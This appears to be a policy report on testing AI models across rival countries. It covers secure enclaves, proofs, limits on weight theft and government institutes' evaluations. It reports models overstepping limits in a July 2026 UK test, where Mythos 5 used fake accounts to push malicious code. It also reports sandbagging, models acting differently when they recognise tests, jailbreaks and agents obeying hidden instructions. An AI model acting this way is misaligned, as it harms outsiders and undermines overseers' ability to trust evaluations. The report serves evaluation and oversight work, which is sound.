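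None of these proposals includes a laboratory visit, but a parallel exercise would avoid several of the problems that have affected military visits. Both sides could work through the same imaginary incident at home, such as an AI agent escaping from its test environment, and then compare responses. Because both would have done the same task, each could see whether the other had answered as fully. Each would still have to rely on the other's account of how its models behave, unless one side let the other test them.

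## Testing a model without taking its weights

When experts from one country test another country's AI model, the host needs to protect the weights and the guests need to protect their test questions. A host that sees the questions can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores unreliable. Questions about weapons or hacking can also reveal what the guests' government knows and fears, so some of them may be classified. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) identifies cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies as especially sensitive.

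Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain why outside testers get stuck. If they send their questions to a company's model over the internet, the company receives them in plain text. If they ask for the weights instead, the company nearly always refuses. Contracts and promises not to keep logs can't rule out an accident, and leaks are common. An earlier study that the paper cites found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models. The benchmark organisation MLCommons therefore publishes only half of its AILuminate safety test and keeps 12,000 questions per language private, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

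### Five levels of access

A host can choose among several setups, which give guests progressively more access.

| Setup | What guests can learn | Main risk to the host | Main risk to the guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions over an interface | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | A rival trains its own model on the answers | The host reads the questions or swaps the model |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do | Dangerous answers leave the building | The host leaves some safeguards in place |
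| Internal access through a controlled interface | How the model reaches its answers | Details of the model's design leak | The host learns the guests' methods |
| The host's secure room | The same, with closer supervision | Guests carry something out | The host's computers record everything |
| A neutral machine | Whatever both sides agree to release | A flaw exposes the weights | A flaw exposes the questions |

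Guests who use an ordinary interface can't be sure which model answered them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions that a paying customer could easily miss, including a smaller model, a compressed copy, different hidden instructions and a stored answer to a similar question. A commercial provider might make such a change to save money, and a host might make one so that its model seems more careful or less capable.

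A version without safeguards answers dangerous requests instead of refusing them, so guests can measure the model's dangerous capabilities. Usually, a rival government wants this information more than any other, and the host is most reluctant to share it. Joint work on safeguards also takes a lot of conversation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact and frequent technical discussions with the two government institutes during critical phases. A host would find this level of contact much harder to offer a rival.

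Guests with internal access can study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while working on a question. They can train a small program to find patterns in the activations, for example to see whether the model processes a test differently from an ordinary request. They can also alter the activations and watch how the answers change, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability that ordinary questions miss, and it shows how easily someone could undo the safeguards. Evaluators often ask for the weights to do this work, but a controlled interface would let them request each operation while the weights stayed on the host's computers.

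Such an interface can still reveal how the host built the model. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before choosing each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and each score is a weighted sum of the activations in its last layer. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the last layer has 8,000 activations, only about 8,000 complete lists of scores can be mathematically independent. Guests who collect slightly more lists than that can work out how many activations the layer has, which companies often keep secret. A host can make the calculation much harder by releasing only the few highest scores.

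In a secure room, guests work at a computer with no outside connection, under managed-access rules like those in the British and Norwegian warhead exercise. The host may allow deeper tests there because it can search people and equipment on the way out. But the guests' questions are no safer than before, because the guests have to type them into the host's computer. To protect both sides' secrets, they need a machine that neither side controls alone.

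### Fixing which model the guests test

Whichever setup they choose, the guests need a record of which model they tested. A cryptographic hash, the short code calculated from a file, can provide one. Before the test, the host calculates

c = H(r, W)

where W is the file of weights, r is a long random number and H is the hash function. The host gives the guests c and keeps r and W. This is called a commitment. The guests can't work backwards from c to the weights, and the host can't find a different file that produces the same code. If the two sides later disagree about which model the guests tested, the host can show the file and the random number to an arbiter, who repeats the calculation.

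Guests can commit to their questions and pass mark in the same way, which would stop them from changing the pass mark after seeing the answers. The random number is essential here because, without it, the host could calculate the code for every pass mark from 0 to 100% and see which one matched.

The host needs to calculate the code only once for each version of the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a developer trained a model, notes that a commitment to released weights can also be used in later audits. But companies often run compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer digits and so have different codes. A commitment also doesn't show that the computer answering the questions has loaded the right file. The guests can get evidence of that from special hardware or a mathematical proof.

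### Secure enclaves

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements, called attestations, about the software it is running. Trask and colleagues combined these features into a test that should hide each side's secrets from the other. It works roughly as follows.

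1. One side rents or supplies the machine and starts the enclave. That side can switch the machine off but gets no other special powers.
2. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates its hash. The chip signs the list of hashes.
3. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of software it has inspected. It also gives the chip a new random number to include in the statement, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
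4. The host sends in the weights and the guests send in the questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. Both sides approve the test program. The enclave runs it, releases only the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Approving the program is awkward when it contains trade secrets, such as how the host runs the model or how the guests score it. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the enclave confirms that those parts use only basic operations from an agreed list, such as adding tables of numbers. None of the listed operations can send data out of the enclave.

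*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) added a public record. The enclave runs the audit and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program to the result, and anyone can look up the statement in a public log. If the host tests a compressed copy, an enclave can make the copy and attest which original it came from. When a customer uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one.

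They tried this with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, in an enclave on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Most of this difference came from the slow processors, since the enclave itself roughly doubled the price. They also had to compress the model to fit, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% uncompressed.

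Newer graphics chips also have enclaves, and these are far faster. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that protection slowed a model with 229 billion weights by about 1.5% on four of NVIDIA's B200 chips and about 3% on eight, although some standard software settings caused slowdowns of 30 to 40%. Both work for a vendor of confidential computing, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection would withstand an attack. Still, speed no longer seems a good reason for a host to refuse.

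### Two trials with outside testers

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried an enclave with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic in 2024. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's data. The researcher who wrote the test worked with fake versions of both, so that the code would run on the real files without anyone having to show them. Each organisation then reviewed and approved the code. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the whole process took 28 minutes on a joint call, including 71 seconds for moving files and computing. A test with classified questions and two governments that distrust each other would presumably take much longer to approve.

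Two years later, in August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that involved real secrets. Outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller proprietary models, in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. The American research institute AVERI tested the model with AILuminate questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a local context.

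However, the machine was not neutral, because it ran in Google's cloud and Google's services signed and checked the attestation. Some of the code that ran the model was also proprietary, and Google decided that replacing it with code the testers could inspect would be too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not confirm the hash of some of the system software, because they could not rebuild it exactly. Trask and colleagues disclose all these weaknesses in *Double Blind Evals*. The trial is good evidence that an enclave can prevent accidental leaks between organisations that already cooperate, but weaker evidence that it would stop a host determined to read a rival's questions.

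Guests can also hide their questions without an enclave by encrypting them in a form the model can compute on. Only the guests can then decrypt the answers. The company Belfort released such a system on 30 November 2026, which runs Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights at two tokens a second, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026). At that speed, 12,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take two weeks. The encryption does not by itself prove which model answered.

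### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a model test, the statement could be that the committed weights produce a certain answer to a certain question. The host's computer turns every step of the calculation into equations, commits to the numbers in them and must then pass random checks. If any step is wrong, the checks will almost certainly fail. The guests don't need to have the weights or trust a chip maker.

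In principle, the host could also prove that the answers earned a certain score without releasing the answers. This would add little work for multiple-choice questions. If a second AI model grades the answers, the host would also have to prove that model's calculations. The host's computer would still have to read the questions, so guests with classified questions would need an enclave or encryption to hide them from the host.

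Proofs are becoming much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a new system that took 92.5 seconds on a single graphics chip to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg and Song both discuss, works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion weights that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The table compares the overhead of the main methods.

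| Method | Model size (weights) | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion | 2.2 times the price of the same work without an enclave |
| Enclave on four graphics chips (Asad and Grunseid) | 229 billion | About 1.5% slower |
| Sable proof (Solberg) | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times as long as producing the tokens |
| FlashProve proof (Song) | 400.7 billion | 71 to 93 times as long, per chip, as an eight-chip server takes to read the same text |

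Solberg estimates that a proof costs 6.4 cents for each 4,096-token request, so proving 12,000 answers would cost about $770. This is cheap for a government, but the system does not yet hide the weights. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and two such tests would require more than that. FlashProve hides the weights, but it works on texts of only 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof confirms just the next token. A test in which a model spends hours trying to break into a computer network could easily involve millions of tokens.

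Both systems also prove the behaviour of a converted copy of the model rather than the original. Ordinary AI chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. This is acceptable for customers but not for exact proofs, so the developers convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Solberg's converted model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. One different token can change the rest of an answer, so proof that the converted copy refused a dangerous request does not establish that the original would refuse it.

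Song proposes checking a random sample of the original model's calculations instead. If half of them were wrong, the chance of 20 checks finding no errors would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million. But under the system's default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Song designed these settings to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, whereas a host trying to hide one alarming answer might have to change only a few words.

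### How long it would take to copy the weights

Guests or a bribed employee might still try to send the weights out through the machine's own connection. A host can defend against this by limiting how much data leaves, a method that Anthropic uses, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, and the only outlet carries 10 megabytes a day. Copying them would take

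10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 days, or about 274 years.

The same limit would barely slow a test. Ten megabytes a day is about 10 million characters of English, enough for 2,500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, so guests could export 12,000 answers in five days. If they used the whole allowance to steal weights, they would get 0.014% of the file in a two-week visit.

The calculation assumes a single outlet and a large file. A thief who compressed the weights tenfold would need 27 years, and one who also had ten outlets would need less than three years. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends making weights harder to compress as well as limiting uploads. Smaller models are more exposed. A model with 8 billion weights, stored in half a byte each, takes up only 4 gigabytes, and a thief could upload it in 400 days. Limiting uploads also doesn't stop someone from carrying the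 weights out on a storage drive.

Even a slow leak can reveal a small secret, such as an encryption key. A compromised server can hide data in its choice of words, and a verifier can look for this by checking whether the model would normally have chosen those words. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking one terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,500, or nine answers of 1,000 tokens. That key might unlock weights stored elsewhere.

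### Learning from the answers

A rival may not need a model's weights, because it can train its own model on the first model's answers, a method called distillation. Developers also distill their own models, and Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes using the method to train the smaller models in that family. Google has an advantage over any guest because it owns the larger model and can use more than the text of its answers, but the text alone is also useful for distillation.

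The outlet in the copying example gives little protection against distillation. Over two weeks it would pass 140 megabytes of text, or about 35,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. This is tiny compared with the size of the weights but could be a substantial set of training examples, especially if the answers include the model's step-by-step reasoning. Guests would not reproduce the whole model this way, but they might improve their own model at the skills they chose to test.

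How much the host loses depends on the model. If it is already on sale, a rival can probably collect more answers by posing as ordinary customers than through a hosted evaluation. An unreleased model or one without safeguards is more sensitive, because guests can get its answers nowhere else. The host can limit the number of questions, withhold the model's step-by-step reasoning or let the enclave release only scores.

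Releasing only scores would put the guests in the same position as the visitors to Wuhan, who received summaries but couldn't take the raw data home. As a compromise, the enclave could release a random sample of complete answers. If the scoring program had misjudged 1% of the answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. In the Gemini trial, AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them. That gives guests a much better basis for their findings, but a host might not allow it if the guests worked for a rival government.

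### What remains unproved

A passed test applies to only one version of a model. The design by Schnabl and colleagues would let customers confirm that they were using the audited version, provided the company ran its service in enclaves. This may become more practical, since OpenAI is testing attested inference for its own service, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). But customers could not check a model that the company uses only internally or supplies to the armed forces. Even the same weights can be more dangerous with different instructions, or with tools that the guests did not test.

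Both states would also have to trust the hardware. The enclaves in these trials used chips or cloud services from American companies, including NVIDIA and Amazon. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails if the chip maker and the cloud provider collude. Chinese officials would probably suspect that Washington could order them to collude, and American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

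Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers. To fake a matching result from an American and a Chinese machine, someone would have to corrupt both. But one compromised machine would be enough to leak the weights or the questions. The arrangement would therefore suit open models and public questions much better than secret ones, for which enclaves are most useful.

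It also matters who houses the machine. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks in which someone inserts a small device between a computer's memory modules and their sockets to extract an enclave's secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attacks exploit a predictable form of memory encryption, which only a hardware change can fix. Guards make a data centre safer from intruders, but a guest may be worried about its owner. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA's security assumptions exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip to probe its connections.

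A third country could house the computer, with guards and cameras from both sides. The two sides could also pick the computer at random from several identical ones, as with the warhead detectors, but this would not reveal a flaw that the manufacturer had built into all of them.

These tools do not improve the test questions. MLCommons warns that a good score on its benchmark means only that the test has not found critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or its developer may have trained it to do so before committing to the weights. In either case the low score would be misleading, even though the hashes matched and the attestation was valid. Guests would have a better chance of noticing this if they could study the activations or fine-tune the model inside the enclave, but the testers in the Gemini trial worked only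 with the model's answers.

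## Government institutes that test another country's AI models

British officials regularly test American AI models before public release. They and the developers trust each other enough to rely on agreements, security rules and frequent conversation instead of a neutral computer or a mathematical proof. These tests are the closest equivalent in AI to a foreign inspection by invitation, although all the known cases have been between allied countries.

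Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The United States set up a similar institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

### From agreement to publication

Testing begins with a voluntary agreement. The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. British testing is also voluntary, though ministers have not ruled out making it compulsory. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that the UK institute was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. His list did not include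 xAI or Meta.

The testers ask for much more access than an ordinary customer gets. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published before it changed its name, lists what they need for a good evaluation. They want the version the company plans to release and a "helpful only" version without the usual refusals. They also want to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model through an interface and talk regularly to the developer's own evaluators. In return, the institute limits each project to a list of named staff and uses code names for the company and the test.

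The institute usually has little time to test a model. Its lightest tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Staff examine surprising results more closely by hand, and the deepest studies take several weeks. To save time, staff write the tasks, scoring rules and a draft report before they get the model. This also makes it harder for anyone to see the scores and then pick a method that makes the model look better or worse.

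The institutes normally give the developer their findings before release, but the public hears later. Their 2024 results were published 28 days after release for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after release for OpenAI's o1. The public may never learn that a test took place, whereas outsiders can notice when the report on an IAEA review of a nuclear plant is missing. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the UK institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

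### The joint tests of late 2024

The British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with each running its own tests. They measured both models' skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Specialists from the US National Security Agency and other departments helped on the American side. The UK institute did not publish its biology results.

For Claude, the British and American institutes also tried to get past the safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the British testers could do so routinely and that the Americans succeeded in most cases with methods anyone could find online. Anthropic was already selling the model when the institutes published these findings, so the arrangement allowed them to release at least some embarrassing results.

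The o1 test shows how much work it takes to get a fair score. The early version the institutes received had trouble using software tools, so staff tried it on practice tasks, adjusted their own programs and ran everything again. Testers with more time might have got better performance from the model. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate to release.

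Even the published scores can be inconsistent. On "apprentice"-level hacking tasks in the British tests, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives o1 36%, ten points below the best comparison model, but the technical report gives it 46%, level with the best. In November the UK institute had tested Claude on what appears to be the same set of 47 tasks. Claude scored 36%, and the best of three other models scored 29%. In December those four models were the comparison group for o1, and the best of them scored 46%. The institute had probably changed its methods, since the models had presumably stayed the same over the month.

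The number of attempts a model gets can change its score. If a model solves a task one time in five, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10). The US institute found that o1 solved 35% of the institute's 40 hacking tasks on an average attempt, but 45% when it had ten tries at each. With only 40 tasks, the standard error of the second figure is about eight percentage points. Two governments could easily run the same test honestly and publish results that looked contradictory.

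### More companies and closer ties to Washington

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide CAISI with models that have weaker safeguards or none. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Microsoft also agreed to work with the UK institute, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

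CAISI also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. One of its aims is now to help the government understand the state of international AI competition. A Chinese company would therefore have good reason to see CAISI as an arm of a rival government as well as a safety laboratory. American companies might think the same about a Chinese institute.

The UK institute's access to US models depends on each company's consent and, perhaps increasingly, on the US government's. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and in principle it could use the same powers to keep a model from foreign testers. It is not publicly known whether the UK institute lost access during those weeks, but by late July it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5.

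### GPT-6.2 Astra and the Zero Energy range

The UK institute recently tested two American models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which represented a small, weakly defended company.

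The institute then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The range represents the network of a company doing sensitive research. The designers had planted a weak route in the earlier range but left none in Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover a way through on its own.

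The testers had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. They must have done several runs at once, since twelve runs of median length would take almost eight days one after another.

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
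| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row leave little doubt that it can usually solve this range, since a model with a 78% success rate would manage that only one time in twenty. The result is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the range had automatic defences but no security staff watching for intruders, and was smaller than most company networks. The testers also gave the models more access at the start than they had intended, so the models in effect began as intruders who already had a foothold. In the next version, the institute plans to test breaking into a network separately from moving around inside it.

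The AI Security Institute regards the Zero Energy result as a minimum, because a model may be able to do more than any one test requires. Nearly every run succeeded, so the test can now separate the strongest models only by speed and cost. The institute expects to test other companies' models in future (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

The institute had unusual control over this test. It built and ran the range and wrote the report, while OpenAI supplied the model and switched off the safeguards. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on its scale, and the institute found that its results supported this rating. The institute published its results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI published its own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra.

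An outside test can make a host seem both more honest and more threatening. The report gives Beijing fairly good evidence that OpenAI had not played down what its models could do. But it also confirms that an American company has a model that can break through strong defences for $168.

The test also didn't show how well the safeguards work. Thesis9 reported that OpenAI told The Guardian it had launched the model with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. To check that claim, the guests would need to test the released version with its safeguards on.

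### What the joint exercises taught

In November 2024 several of these institutes formed an international network. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute (2026). China is not a member. The members have published three joint exercises, which they ran mainly to find out why institutes that test the same model get different results.

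| Exercise | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | General knowledge, invented facts and several languages |
| February 2025, multilingual part | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and UK | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine | AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity |

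In the first exercise, the three institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and found that the results could change with small differences in method and with how much effort each tester put into getting the best performance from the model.

The second exercise covered languages including Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institutes translated dangerous requests and had both people and another AI model judge the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers both the safeguards and the judges' performance. The human and AI judges sometimes disagreed, and the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than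 in others.

A judge that misses more unsafe answers in one language than in another can make a model look safer in the first language than it is in the second, even when it is equally safe in both. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of requests in both English and Telugu, but the judge misses 5% of the unsafe answers in English and 25% in Telugu. The model would appear to be unsafe 19% of the time in English and 15% in Telugu. American and Chinese testers would have the same problem if they compared results in English and Mandarin.

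In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, which covered nine languages, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). For leaks and fraud, the institutes tested two models as agents and used two others as judges. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) treats the scores as less important than the problems of method. For example, the people who checked the AI judges could see the judges' verdicts and may have been swayed by them. Their agreement with the judges would therefore be weaker evidence than if they had decided first.

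The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later published exercise. The network has since concentrated on measurement. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego that December to discuss good practice in automated testing. NIST (2026) said CAISI would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests.

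The network's first exercise would be fairly easy for the United States and China to copy. Each side could download the same open model, test it at home with agreed questions and then compare scores. Any mismatch would show them where their methods differed before they tried to test something secret.

### Testing without an invitation

CAISI released its evaluation of three DeepSeek models at the end of September 2025. The models' weights are public, so CAISI downloaded them and ran the tests on its own servers, where DeepSeek could not see the questions or swap the model. When the testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their task.

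These large differences matter to anyone who wants to build a product on the downloaded model, but they are a less reliable guide to DeepSeek's own service. In a paper in Nature earlier that month, DeepSeek's researchers had rated the safety of their R1 model as moderate by itself and much better when combined with the company's separate filtering system. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get that system, but an invited tester could have examined the model with and without it.

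The evaluation was also part of a commercial and political contest. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept as a test of safety.

In February 2025, after several countries had restricted DeepSeek on official devices, China's foreign ministry accused them of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology. Cai Cuihong expressed a similar worry in 2026, warning against tests that the United States had designed alone. A government can learn a lot by testing a rival's model uninvited, but the developer has little reason to consider the results fair or to answer questions about them.

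The UK's AI Security Institute has tested open models, with less political comment. In 2026 it found that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months in 2025. The open models included two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute cautioned that the finding did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The comparison is more useful because the institute gave Chinese and American models the same tasks, though it still couldn't test unreleased Chinese models.

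### China's counterpart

China launched its counterpart to the foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing organisations rather than a single government laboratory, and its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research institute under China's industry ministry. The association mainly represents China in international discussions, while its members do their own research and testing.

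The Chinese state reviews models through a different channel. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which is concerned with political content as well as other harms. A foreign government looking for a partner would therefore find the technical experts and the legal power in separate places. CAISI and the UK institute are easier to deal with because they combine technical staff with direct access to ministers.

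No Chinese developer is publicly known to have let a foreign government institute test an unreleased model, and no American developer is known to have let a Chinese government institute do so. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that included outside testing, but the commitments let companies choose the testers.

Chinese researchers have published safety tests of American models already on the market. Testing these models is harder for them than testing Chinese models is for Americans, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Chinese researchers who do get access can test the models only with their safeguards on.

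### When the model recognises the test

Even when testers and developers cooperate fully, their results can be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. More capable models have been released since.

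A clean result is much weaker evidence if a model can recognise tests and behave well in them. In the earlier example, close scrutiny found 80% of real problems, and a clean visit raised the guests' belief that the host was sound to 0.90. If an unsafe model recognised 60% of the tests and behaved well in those, the guests would find only 32% of problems, and a clean visit should leave their belief at 0.74. A bad result is harder to explain away, because a model might hide its hacking ability but can't take over the Zero Energy network without it.

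An accident at the UK institute in July 2026 showed that testing can itself put outsiders at risk. During hacking tests with internet access and the developers' filters switched off, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eWEEK. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm to anyone outside. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes extensive work since then to contain and monitor tests. The models had no internet access in the Zero Energy runs.

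Britain and Anthropic could treat this as an accident, and each could investigate it and publish its own analysis. If a Chinese institute had been testing an American model, or the reverse, the victim's government might well have taken it for a deliberate attack. Host and guest would need to agree beforehand on how to contain the model and whom to call if it got out.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its reasoning was unsound. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers therefore advised testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model appears to believe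 that nothing is real.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK institute and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. Improved training should also make a model behave better when customers use it, but awareness of a test may not. Testers could make their tasks harder to recognise as tests by basing them on records of real use, but the developer holds most of those records and would be reluctant to show them to a rival's government.

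## What AI companies have opened to outside examiners, and what they hold back

The British and American institutes have done most of their known testing without working from a developer's offices. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and let private evaluators work on their premises, read internal records and talk to staff. The companies chose these evaluators and had little reason to suspect them of working for a rival. A foreign government could hardly expect better terms, so the agreements roughly show the most it could ask for.

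### What a visitor could see

A company could show visitors some things at almost no cost, while others would give a rival much of the company's advantage.

| What the host shows | What it can prove | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | What the company has told its staff to do | Little, since companies publish much of this |
| Test results | What the company found when it looked | What its unreleased models can do, and which dangers it can't yet measure |
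| Incident records | Whether staff notice failures and fix them | Weak points in the company's defences |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the policies | Methods, plans and whom to recruit |
| Training procedures | Whether training rewards bad behaviour | How to build a better model |
| Unreleased models | What a future product can do | The same, plus answers to train on |
| Weights | Very little, unless guests can run them | Everything needed to use the model |
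| Data centres | How much power and how many chips the host has | Layout, suppliers and security arrangements |

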